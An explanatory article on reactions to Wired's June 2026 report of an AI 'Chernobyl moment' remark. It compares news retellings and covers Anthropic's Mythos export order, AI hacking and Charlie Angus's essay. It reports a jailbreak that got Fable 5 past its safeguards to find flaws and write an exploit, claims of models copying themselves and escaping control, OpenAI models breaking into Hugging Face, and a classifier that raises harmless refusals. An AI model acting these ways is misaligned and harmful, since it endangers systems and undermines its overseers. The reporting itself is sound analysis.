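# Reactions to Wired's June 2026 report on an AI "Chernobyl moment"

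## The Wired report and the Chernobyl comparison

In June 2026 the American technology magazine Wired published an article about an AI conference in Beijing and the worries of Chinese and American researchers about where the technology was heading. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a Chinese research institute, had organised the conference. One participant, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Wired that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". The phrase usually means an AI disaster grave enough to turn the public against the technology for a long time, as the 1986 reactor accident did for nuclear power. Writers in five countries soon took it up:

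- **25 June, United States.** Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), a newsletter item of three paragraphs, closed with Casper's words. Wired must therefore have published by that day.
- **30 June, United States.** Landymore (2026), in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"*, gave the remark an article of its own on the technology site Futurism.
- **1 July, Ukraine.** Kaduk (Кадук, 2026), in *Чернобыльский момент* ("Chernobyl moment"), retold Futurism's article in Russian for the magazine Focus.
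- **2 July, Taiwan.** ETtoday's *AI恐迎「車諾比時刻」？* (2026) ("Is AI facing a 'Chernobyl moment'?") told the story in Chinese and credited Wired.
- **3 July, Poland.** Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026) ("They fear an AI catastrophe. They speak of a 'Chernobyl moment'") also credited Wired.
- **July, Canada.** The politician Charlie Angus built an essay on the comparison: Angus, in *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence*, moves from Wired's report to a long list of alarming AI incidents.

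This account of Wired's article is based on these six pieces, not on the article itself. They agree on the main points, but their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than six independent accounts would be, because Kaduk credits Futurism rather than Wired.

### What Wired reported

Spider's Web gives the most detailed account of the conference. The conference's main topics included the risks of increasingly advanced AI models, and scientists from both China and the United States took part. Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto also participated. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages over an open network. Barto won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for early work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The Chernobyl comparison came from Casper, who joined remotely.

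Landymore quotes Casper as arguing that AI's benefits and harms are global, and that it shows "a consistent tendency for new capabilities to eventually proliferate". If that is right, others elsewhere will later be able to build whatever the leading company can build this year, and no country can keep the danger out by being careful at home. Casper then said that almost everyone in AI could agree that the field did not need a Chernobyl moment, but did not explain the comparison further.

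That is probably true, but people who all want to avoid a catastrophe can still disagree about how likely one is, what would cause it, and how much progress they would give up to prevent it.

The accounts differ on where Casper made the remark. ETtoday says he made it at the conference, while Landymore and Spider's Web say he was talking to Wired. The second version is likelier because Spider's Web distinguishes his remote appearance from his conversation with the magazine. The difference matters somewhat because a comment to an American reporter is weaker evidence of a shared Chinese and American position than a statement to an audience in Beijing would be. Angus attributes the fear of a "Chernobyl" moment to Chinese researchers and does not mention Casper.

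Chinese researchers did voice related concerns, mostly about hacking. According to Spider's Web, the participants thought cybersecurity problems were more likely than the kind of AI revolt seen in films. Semafor reports that experts told Wired that rivalry without cooperation carried cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both powers. Kaduk writes that Lin Yun of Shanghai Jiao Tong University expects hackers to gain the advantage in the near future, though AI can also strengthen defences. Lin wants countries to reach a similar understanding of the risks, which would make common safety principles easier to write, and to share some information without revealing sensitive details. Casper pointed to how Washington and Moscow worked to reduce nuclear risk during the Cold War.

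A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent asked to find a way into a company's network could in principle scan the machines, read the code that runs on them, try an attack, look at the result and try another. Landymore worries that agents and coding tools increase the scale of attacks and lower the skill an attacker needs.

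The third term, *open-weight model*, means a model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. The developer can do none of this once people run the model on their own machines, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. *Red Lines*, an American report on Chinese AI and national security dated 1 June 2026, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable open-weight models and treats the practice as part of a growing threat to the United States.

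By contrast, Wired's article apparently also cited an unnamed person at a Chinese AI company, who said that safety was one reason the country's advanced models were no longer all being released openly. Kaduk and ETtoday both repeat this, though ETtoday says more cautiously that *some* advanced models are no longer fully open. Both claims can be true if Chinese companies hold back their strongest models and continue to publish the rest. However, the safety explanation comes from one anonymous employee, and a company may have commercial reasons for keeping its best model to itself.

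### The accident, and two things the comparison can mean

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned during a safety test, and wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that the accident released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb. CNAS (2023) blames "a failure of simple safety measures", which the authorities made worse by mishandling the crisis. An exclusion zone twice the size of London remains largely abandoned. Estimates of premature deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands because the higher estimates consist mostly of cancer deaths spread over decades and large populations, which nobody can distinguish from those that would have occurred anyway.

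CNAS had made the comparison three years before the Beijing conference, also when writing about AI in China, so Casper did not invent it. The lesson CNAS drew from 1986 was that the superpowers were absorbed in an arms race that could have ended the world, while the more ordinary danger of experimental technology being handled carelessly got less attention than it deserved.

Casper's phrase could refer to the disaster itself, with many people dead or systems that a society depends on out of action, or to the lasting loss of public trust that followed. Landymore thinks he meant both, and argues that the fear is also of an event that would "irreversibly tarnish" AI's image and stifle its development. ETtoday and Spider's Web read the remark the same way. Kaduk notes that the accident slowed the growth of nuclear power and that some countries are giving it up. This reading is sensible, but it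 is the journalists' interpretation, since Casper did not specify what he meant.

A disaster and a loss of public trust need not occur together. Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll differ by a factor of perhaps a hundred, and nuclear power lost the public's trust regardless of which is right. An AI disaster could cause serious harm without a similar loss of trust. If an attack using AI agents shut down several hospitals, investigators might spend months establishing what part the AI had played, and by then the public might well see the attack as a hacking incident rather than an AI disaster.

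The two dangers also frighten different people. Patients in those hospitals would suffer from the attack however the newspapers covered it. An AI company could also lose its market, and a researcher who expects great benefits from AI might most fear that a frightened public would forgo them. Testing and better security reduce both dangers, but a company that cared only about trust could also try to hide its accidents, as the Soviet government did after Chernobyl.

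The analogy also fits poorly with the danger that most retellings attach to it, because Chernobyl was an accident and a cyberattack is deliberate. The comparison fits better if the "accident" is the decision to release a model that attackers can misuse, or if an AI agent causes the damage without being told to. Landymore's article mentions fears of AI escaping human control, but it is mostly about hackers.

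### Claude Mythos and the order of 12 June

Hacking was a widespread concern in June 2026, largely because of the American company Anthropic and its Claude models. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos, without releasing it to the public. The programmer Simon Willison explained that day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), that only a small set of partners received access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic judged it so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The preview version had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

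A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that could let an attacker in. The attacker still needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access. Landymore doesn't separate finding flaws from exploiting them when he writes that Anthropic held the model back "purportedly" because it could easily break into all those systems. He is also more suspicious than Willison, and suggests that AI companies have partly stoked the alarm themselves. A company does benefit from a reputation for building something too powerful to sell, but it also loses sales by holding the model back, and defenders do need time to repair flaws before attackers find them.

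On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order was an export control, a government limit on which foreign buyers or users may obtain a technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access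 After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model's safeguards fail to stop them. Fable 5 had then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

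Anthropic argued in its defence that other models could do the same things. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the test is the right one, because a jailbreak adds danger only to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, halt nearly all new frontier models.

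On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, the day Landymore's article appeared, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests than before.

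*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW, lists the conditions of the settlement from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic must look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company did not meet these conditions or if circumstances changed. Angus, writing in July, describes the cut-off at some length but does not mention that it had ended.

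Sobhan also reports that, on the day the controls were lifted, CIA director John Ratcliffe likened the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Such weapons are dangerous mainly in an enemy's hands, so his comparison suits a policy of keeping foreigners away from the technology. Casper's comparison is with a nuclear power station, which can ruin the country that built it as well as its neighbours. An order that restricts users by nationality does little about that danger, and it cannot recall an open-weight model that people around the world have already downloaded.

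## How four news sites retold the report: Futurism, Focus, ETtoday and Spider's Web

Casper's remark was short and fairly mild. Between 30 June and 3 July, four news sites reported it in English, Russian, Chinese and Polish, under headlines about mass casualties, a world-changing catastrophe and a rare joint appeal by American and Chinese scholars. Most of their changes to the story were small, and a few made it more cautious. The larger changes either made the disaster sound bigger or made it seem that more people had warned of it.

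### The four articles

The headline of Landymore's Futurism article begins "Top AI Researchers Terrified of a 'Chernobyl Moment'" and defines the moment as "a Mass Casualty Event, or Worse" that turns the world against AI forever. The picture below it shows a skull. Casper's quoted words don't mention casualties, and he doesn't sound terrified. He was offering the one point he thought almost everyone in AI could agree on. The plural "researchers" is also an exaggeration, since the comparison came from Casper. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Landymore's, and the article itself is calmer.

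That text opens with American and Chinese researchers calling for global cooperation because unchecked development could end in catastrophe. Landymore presents this policy proposal as the researchers' wish, not his own. After quoting Casper, he lists other fears about AI, from "Skynet-style scenarios" (Skynet is the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films) to mass unemployment. He then focuses on hackers, a worry he ties to AI's success at writing code.

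Futurism used the comparison before Wired did. In March, Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* retold a report by The Economist that company heads feared a disaster that would make AI "publicly toxic". Landymore could therefore already draw on that meaning when Casper used the phrase without explaining it. Landymore returned to the comparison in November with *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (2026), about a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

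Kaduk's article in Focus appeared a day after Futurism's and credits Futurism for both the story and the picture. Its headline predicts a catastrophe "that will change the world", and the blunter browser-tab title reads "Experts warn of a new Chernobyl disaster: AI will be the cause". Casper had said that AI does not need such a disaster, which is not a prediction that one will happen.

Kaduk opens with the 1986 explosion, a natural choice for a Ukrainian magazine, and then shortens Casper's remarks. He keeps the benefits and harms but drops the point that new capabilities tend to spread. The omission matters because this is Casper's reason for thinking that no country can deal with the danger alone. Kaduk also doesn't mention that Casper never explained the comparison. Instead, he writes that researchers believe AI could cause a global catastrophe after which the world will never be the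 same, so a reader would take this definition to be the researchers' own.

The claim about Claude Mythos grew through small edits. Landymore had already changed finding flaws in "every major operating system" to breaking into them, though he added "purportedly". Kaduk dropped "purportedly" and "major" and wrote that Mythos can hack any operating system. He kept Landymore's suspicion that AI companies feed such fears, which is odd given that he states flatly that the fear is correct. The policy he reports is again global cooperation, along with Lin Yun's hope for common safety principles.

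ETtoday asks in its headline whether AI is facing a Chernobyl moment and says that American and Chinese scholars have made a rare joint call for safety standards. The article's first sentence instead reports a joint call for stronger international cooperation, and the rest of the article describes no joint appeal. It describes Casper speaking in Beijing and, separately, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University professor whom it doesn't name (Lin Yun, in Kaduk's version). Only the professor mentions standards, and he says only that they would be easier to write if countries understood the risks in a similar way. Kaduk quotes Lin directly, and in that quotation he mentions common safety principles but not technical standards. One of the two outlets has altered Lin's statement, more likely ETtoday, because it paraphrases him.

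Landymore had already written that researchers from both countries "are calling for global cooperation", so ETtoday had to change little to report a joint call. It added "jointly" and "rare". To a Taiwanese reader, this would be much bigger news than two academics answering a reporter's questions, since it would suggest that experts from the two rival powers had met and agreed on something.

ETtoday opens with mass casualties and major cyberattacks, followed by the lasting loss of public trust. Elsewhere it is more careful than the other retellings. Kaduk writes that Lin expects hackers to gain the advantage, while ETtoday reports the professor's view as being that hackers *may* be the first to benefit from AI and that defenders can benefit in the long run. It also mentions that open models help research by making it more transparent. But it leaves out Anthropic and the suspicion that companies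 stoke the alarm, which is the main reason to discount the warning.

Spider's Web published last, and Malwina Kuśmierek's article describes the conference most fully. Her headline, "They fear an AI catastrophe", is the plainest of the four. She opens with the race between the United States and China and defines a Chernobyl moment by the loss of trust that would follow. The experts she cites in the opening blame uncontrolled development, which implies that some control is the remedy, but she names no particular rule there.

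Even so, Spider's Web also increases the number of people making the Chernobyl comparison. Its opening paragraph attributes the comparison to experts from both countries, but further down only Casper makes it. The Polish wording also strengthens his "doesn't need" to something closer to "must not live to see".

### Who borrowed from whom

| | Landymore | Kaduk | ETtoday | Spider's Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
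| Credits | Wired | Futurism | Wired | Wired |
| Where Casper made the remark | to Wired | no setting given | at the conference | to Wired |
| Notes that Casper did not explain it | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Who interprets the comparison | Landymore, as an inference | "researchers" | outside opinion in general | Kuśmierek, as plain fact |

All four articles ultimately draw on Wired, so Casper's words appearing in each is not evidence that they borrowed from one another. The material that Landymore seems to have added himself is better evidence, especially his explanation of the Chernobyl comparison. He notes that Casper did not elaborate, infers that the fear is of damage to AI's reputation as well as the catastrophe itself, and ends with the shadow that Chernobyl still casts over nuclear power.

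ETtoday makes the same four points as Futurism in the same order. A journalist who had never seen the Futurism article could easily reach the same meaning, because it is the obvious one, but would be less likely to make the same four points in that order. The main change is that ETtoday says people "generally believe" what Landymore, a single American journalist, had inferred in an article published less than two days earlier.

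Two other details point the same way. ETtoday's first sentence mentions mass casualties, which appear in Futurism's headline but not in Casper's quoted words. ETtoday also gets wrong where Casper was speaking. Landymore introduces him as someone "who spoke at a major AI conference in Beijing this month" before adding that he "told *Wired*". Someone shortening that sentence in a hurry could easily place the remark at the conference, which ETtoday also calls a major AI conference in Beijing.

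The rest of ETtoday's article follows nearly the same order as Kaduk's: hackers, open models, the source at a Chinese company, and the Shanghai professor. Kaduk credits only Futurism, so this is presumably Futurism's order. ETtoday labels its piece a compiled report, which in Taiwanese newsrooms means a story assembled from other outlets' reporting. It very probably worked from Futurism, and perhaps from Wired as well. This isn't proven, because each outlet could have taken the shared points, in that order, directly from Wired.

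The evidence that Spider's Web drew on Futurism is much weaker. Kuśmierek names the organiser, two famous participants and Casper's remote appearance, whereas Landymore mentions the conference only briefly, so she must have had Wired's article or some other full account. Her explanation of the comparison is structured like Landymore's, and both open by conceding that Casper had not said what he meant. She may have read Landymore's article too, but one similar paragraph is weak evidence of that.

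Focus, ETtoday and Spider's Web agree with Futurism about what Casper meant, but their agreement gives readers little more help in judging how seriously to take the story than Futurism alone had given.

### What Casper had already written

Casper's own writing is better evidence of what he meant. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, an essay published in The Wire China on 14 June 2026, he and Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies Chinese AI governance, warned that incidents involving powerful open-weight models would cause direct harm and would also "likely invite a public backlash in both the U.S. and China", with bad consequences for open models generally. They then wrote that officials in both countries should be able to agree that "open-weight AI doesn't need a 'Chernobyl Moment'".

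Landymore guessed correctly that Casper meant both the harm and the backlash. Casper had said so at least two weeks earlier, so any of the four sites could have cited him instead of inferring it.

But the essay, unlike the headlines, is about open-weight AI rather than AI as a whole. Loke and Casper fear losing a "thriving open model ecosystem", which they regard as valuable, while Futurism mentions open models only as something that makes the danger worse. The essay also refers to "incidents" and doesn't specify a death toll. "Mass casualty event" is not an absurd gloss, since the essay mentions biosecurity alongside hacking and a biological attack could kill a great many people, but it is much more specific than anything Casper wrote.

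In the June essay, officials "should be able to agree", and in the remark to Wired, "almost everyone in AI can agree". Both times Casper uses Chernobyl to identify a minimum on which rivals might cooperate. Neither sentence is a forecast, though a reader who knew only the headlines would probably think he was making one.

### Hackers who need less skill

All four articles connect the comparison with hacking. Landymore and ETtoday both say that AI agents and coding tools let attackers do more with less skill. Kaduk repeats the conclusion that hackers could easily use agents for devastating attacks but leaves out these reasons.

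Both reasons depend on how much patient work hacking takes. One person can search, attack and retry only a few targets at a time, but many copies of an agent can run at once. The person who starts them no longer needs to know how each step works.

When the articles appeared, there was some public evidence for this, but not much. In May, *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) had described the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Landymore links the words "devastating cyberattacks" to another Futurism story, Dupré's *Get Ready for a Catastrophic Leak That Reveals All Your Messages*, about the danger of hackers exposing people's private messages and search histories. Such a leak could wreck careers and marriages, but it would be far less severe than a mass casualty event.

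The evidence is much stronger now. On 16 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's threat analysts had found a system called exploit_agent. Matthews (2026) explains in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that the system reads the updates software developers publish, works out which flaw each update repairs, and writes an attack on computers that do not have the update yet. It can then carry out the attack without a person directing each step.

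This method works because an update has to change the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the new version with the old one can see where the flaw was. Everyone who has not yet installed the update is at risk. Skilled hackers have long made such comparisons by hand. If a program can make them quickly, users have less time to install the update before an attack.

Google's analysts found exploit_agent and data from victims on a server that its operator had left exposed. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded. Matthews also describes a tool that scanned organisations across Asia for weaknesses, and a system called CAIRN that turned up in intrusions against organisations including some in the American aerospace sector. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said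 most attackers were still going after known, unrepaired flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

That is good evidence for the claim about scale, but there is less evidence for the claim about skill. Google warned that the technology *could* open such attacks to criminals with little expertise, which was roughly Landymore's position in June. Leaving a server exposed may suggest that an operator lacks skill, but experts make mistakes like that too. Otto adds that the new tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, which gives defenders something to look for.

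More attacks by less skilled people may never lead to a Chernobyl moment. The phrase suggests one shocking event, but easier hacking would probably lead mostly to many ordinary crimes, such as data theft and extortion, spread over thousands of victims. The public might get used to these, as it did to spam.

But the number of attempts matters even if the typical attempt is no better than before. If ten times as many people could try to attack a hospital network or a power grid, the chance that somebody succeeds would go up. It would probably go up by less than a factor of ten, because the newcomers are assumed to be less skilled and because damaging physical equipment takes knowledge that has little to do with writing code. This argument makes the cyberattack reading of Casper's remark plausible, but that reading requires a rare, very bad attack, and the evidence so far is about common, less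 serious ones.

### Open-weight models

The retellings present open-weight models as increasing the risk. ETtoday says they lack the safety controls of commercial models, and Kaduk says they lack the control that leading models have. The basic point is sound. Loke and Casper add that, according to researchers, people with a limited computing budget and varying expertise could improve such models and direct them toward harm.

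They also write that open models have consistently lagged only a few months behind closed ones. If the lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model with hacking skills like those of Mythos within a year of its announcement in April, and perhaps much sooner. In ChinaTalk's July discussion *Kimi and Xi*, one speaker thought China might already be closer to a Mythos-like model than people supposed. Holding back a frontier model therefore gives defenders a few useful months to repair their software but does not remove the danger.

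The contrast with "commercial" or "leading" models is less sound, because a model with open weights can also come from a company and top a leaderboard. On 16 July, two weeks after the articles, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day the model had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, or programming the parts of a website that users see.

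It also has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. So "anyone can run it" is true mainly of people who can rent a lot of hardware, which a criminal gang with money could do but the bored teenager could not.

Open-weight developers also differ greatly in their safety work and have no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in several countries including the United States and China. Publishing the weights also has a safety advantage that ETtoday's remark about transparency only touches on. Loke and Casper point out that researchers anywhere can inspect and test an open model without trusting the company or country that made it.

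OpenAI announced that two of its own models had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Checks on customers don't help when a commercial developer's own models get out of hand. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, a Chinese open-source model then offered a solution for the defence.

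### The remark about Chinese companies

Kaduk and ETtoday each give one sentence to the source at a Chinese AI company, whose claim may be the most consequential in either article. An American company gains little by withholding a dangerous model if a Chinese company soon publishes an equivalent. If Chinese companies were also holding back for safety, the two sides would already be doing some of what the researchers asked for, without an agreement.

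Moonshot released Kimi K3 fifteen days after Kaduk's article, contradicting his account that China no longer releases its advanced models openly. The next day, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". On a first reading, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk took the speech as a strident endorsement of keeping models open.

ETtoday's version says that *some* advanced models are no longer fully open, which is compatible with all of this, and Chinese officials had shown signs of concern. According to Loke and Casper, China's internet regulator last year urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank with government ties tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. The Wire China notes that openness has suited both Beijing and the industry so far but that limits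 may now be necessary, and that Xi warned about AI's advance in his speech as well as praising open source.

It is also uncertain what the source meant by "safety", because the Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* both cover safety and security. The worry could have been that criminals would misuse the models, or that publishing them would expose the company or the country to some other risk.

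Outsiders also cannot tell from the pattern of releases whether the reason was genuine, because fear of misuse and a wish to charge for the best model would produce the same pattern. To distinguish them, an outsider would need to know which dangerous tasks the model could do in tests, how much it helped an unskilled attacker, and whether the company would publish the weights if those results were harmless.

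## Charlie Angus's essay "The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence"

On 8 July 2026, five days after the last of the four news articles, Charlie Angus published an essay that uses Wired's report mainly as an introduction. He wants to persuade his readers, and most of his material is unrelated to the Beijing conference.

Angus sat in the Canadian House of Commons from 2004 to 2025 for the New Democratic Party (NDP), which is to the left of the governing Liberals. He came second in the party's 2017 leadership race, and has also worked as a journalist and played in a punk band. In January 2025 he started *The Resistance*, a Substack newsletter largely about the threat he sees from Donald Trump's administration. For example, *I Stand Corrected* (2026), published two weeks before the Chernobyl essay, accused Canadian officials of showing no urgency about American interference in a referendum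 in Alberta.

He had been arguing with technology companies for much longer. He became his party's spokesman on digital issues in 2007. *Confessions of a former digital utopian* (Angus, 2019), his opinion piece for the Ottawa newspaper The Hill Times, described the big platforms as near-monopolies that no single country could control. His main opponent then was Facebook. He had complained to Canada's privacy commissioner about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. When the federal and British Columbian commissioners reported on the case, he responded in the NDP's *Angus' Complaint Well-Founded, Will Support Privacy Commissioner Legal Battle Against Facebook* (2019) that nothing had really changed at Facebook. He agreed to let the federal commissioner take the complaint to court.

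A month later Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, who ran Facebook, failed to appear before a committee of legislators from 11 countries. Angus moved that the committee's chair summon them the next time they entered Canada, and the motion passed unanimously. The NDP (2019) quoted him as wanting to end "the Wild West of self-regulation". He makes much the same complaint about AI companies in 2026, although he now thinks far more is at stake.

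### The argument

Angus begins by arguing that China, the United States and private companies are racing to build "the ultimate power machine" and that nothing protects the public. He doesn't explain why racing makes the technology more dangerous, but the usual reason is that a company that stops to test its model loses ground to one that doesn't, so each may take risks that all of them would rather avoid.

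He then argues that the newest systems are starting to slip out of their makers' control and can increasingly hack into other systems, copy themselves and move to other machines. A program that has copied itself elsewhere is harder to stop than one that exists in one place, because the developer has to find every copy. Most of the studies and incidents in the essay are meant to support his claim about the loss of control.

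Meanwhile, governments are adopting AI quickly. Angus lists police profiling, hospitals, pensions and legal preparation, and objects that AI models still "hallucinate", or present false answers as true. Inventing a court case is a different kind of failure from escaping human control. Angus doesn't explain how the two are connected, but a government that tolerates known small faults may be careless about larger ones, and AI becomes harder to switch off as more offices come to depend on it.

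Finally, Angus says that politicians have ignored the scientists. His main example is a 2023 statement in which AI experts said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Nobody seemed to notice", he writes. That overstates the case, because within six months Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, and Canada, China and the United States had signed its declaration. It would have been more accurate to say that governments noticed and then did little that binds the companies.

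The biggest gap in Angus's argument is the step from misbehaviour in today's models to the end of humanity. He supports it by citing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who argue in a book that a superintelligence able to replicate and defend itself would be fatal. He also repeats their point that nobody understands how AI models "think". That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, and the other researchers he mentions put the odds at between 10 and 50%. Even a 10% chance would justify a great deal of regulation, so he doesn't need Yudkowsky and Soares's more certain claim.

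### What he takes from Wired

Angus describes Wired's report in one sentence, then includes a quote, presumably also from Wired, in which an unnamed Chinese researcher compares the race to driving faster as the road narrows and the fog thickens. Angus attributes the fear of a "Chernobyl" moment only to Chinese researchers, whereas the news sites treated the story as a warning from both countries.

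Crediting the Chinese side could have helped Angus's case. A common objection to regulating AI in the West is that China would keep developing it, and that objection is weaker if Chinese scientists are worried too. Angus doesn't make this point, and he leaves out the researchers' wish for international cooperation, which Futurism, Focus and ETtoday all reported.

He also focuses on a different danger. The researchers in Beijing worried mostly about hacking. In the essay, the hacker is usually the AI itself, and Angus moves quickly from hacking to superhuman AI and extinction. These dangers need different remedies. If criminals are using AI agents to break into hospitals, fixing software and restricting access to the strongest models would help a lot. Neither would be enough against an AI system that its developer couldn't control, because the dangerous step would be building it.

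Angus also gives Chernobyl a different meaning. For Landymore and the others, the public's lasting loss of trust was part of what AI researchers feared. Angus closes by asking in what world anyone would hope that a Chernobyl event, "in the best-case scenario", would be needed to bring people to their senses. He treats the public's alarm as useful, but is appalled that so many people might have to be hurt first. In this sense Chernobyl is a *warning shot*, an incident that does limited harm but shows that a much worse one is possible.

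He isn't consistent about this. Earlier he uses "the Chernobyl scenario" to introduce war games in which AI models chose to use nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would be far worse than a warning. The comparison also doesn't fit extinction, because people survived Chernobyl and could learn from it.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Angus reports that some people saw the June order restricting Anthropic's newest models as Trump's retaliation for an earlier quarrel. In his telling, Anthropic rejected a Pentagon plan for "self-directed killing machines without human oversight" and insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Trump then cancelled the agreement and gave the contract to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, eagerly accepted Trump's terms but backtracked after a public outcry.

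Angus's outline is right, and Anthropic did insist on two limits, but the dispute was about contract terms rather than a particular weapon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive says the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models (Amodei, 2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) That clause could have allowed Claude to run autonomous weapons, so Angus's worry has a basis, though Amodei doesn't mention a plan to build any.

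Anthropic also didn't reject such weapons on principle. Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous ones, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's frontier models are too unreliable for the job, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together on making them more reliable. This concern is closer to the 1986 accident than anything else in Angus's essay, because the danger comes from trusted people operating a machine that isn't ready. Angus loses that comparison by turning the dispute into one about killing machines.

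Amodei argues that a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out mass surveillance, because the law lets the American government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life, and do so for millions of people.

Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic after the talks failed (Fortune, 2026). The administration also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that OpenAI claimed to have won the same restrictions in a different way. Angus's statement that Trump "gave the contract" to OpenAI makes the replacement sound more complete than it was, because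 by June the Pentagon was also testing models from Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

OpenAI says Altman did not simply accept Trump's terms. It lists three "red lines" in its dealings with the Pentagon: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also claims that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. The Intercept (2026) was sceptical and warned readers not to expect any proof.

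Altman's own announcement gives some reason for doubt, because he wrote that the Pentagon "reflects" OpenAI's principles "in law and policy". If the contract prohibited only what the law already prohibited, it would be compatible with "any lawful use" and would leave open the gap Amodei had described. That would explain how OpenAI could get an agreement so soon after Anthropic had failed, though the Pentagon may also have been more willing to compromise with a company it wasn't fighting in public.

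The changes that OpenAI announced a few days later support this reading. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new terms would explicitly cover commercially purchased data, such as phone location records. They would also prevent the Pentagon's intelligence agencies from using OpenAI's services without a separate contract change. If the original deal had clearly closed the gap, OpenAI would have had little need to add these terms. The new language still forbids only "intentional" domestic surveillance, and legal experts questioned how anyone would enforce it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new language a significant improvement on surveillance but pointed out that it didn't address autonomous weapons.

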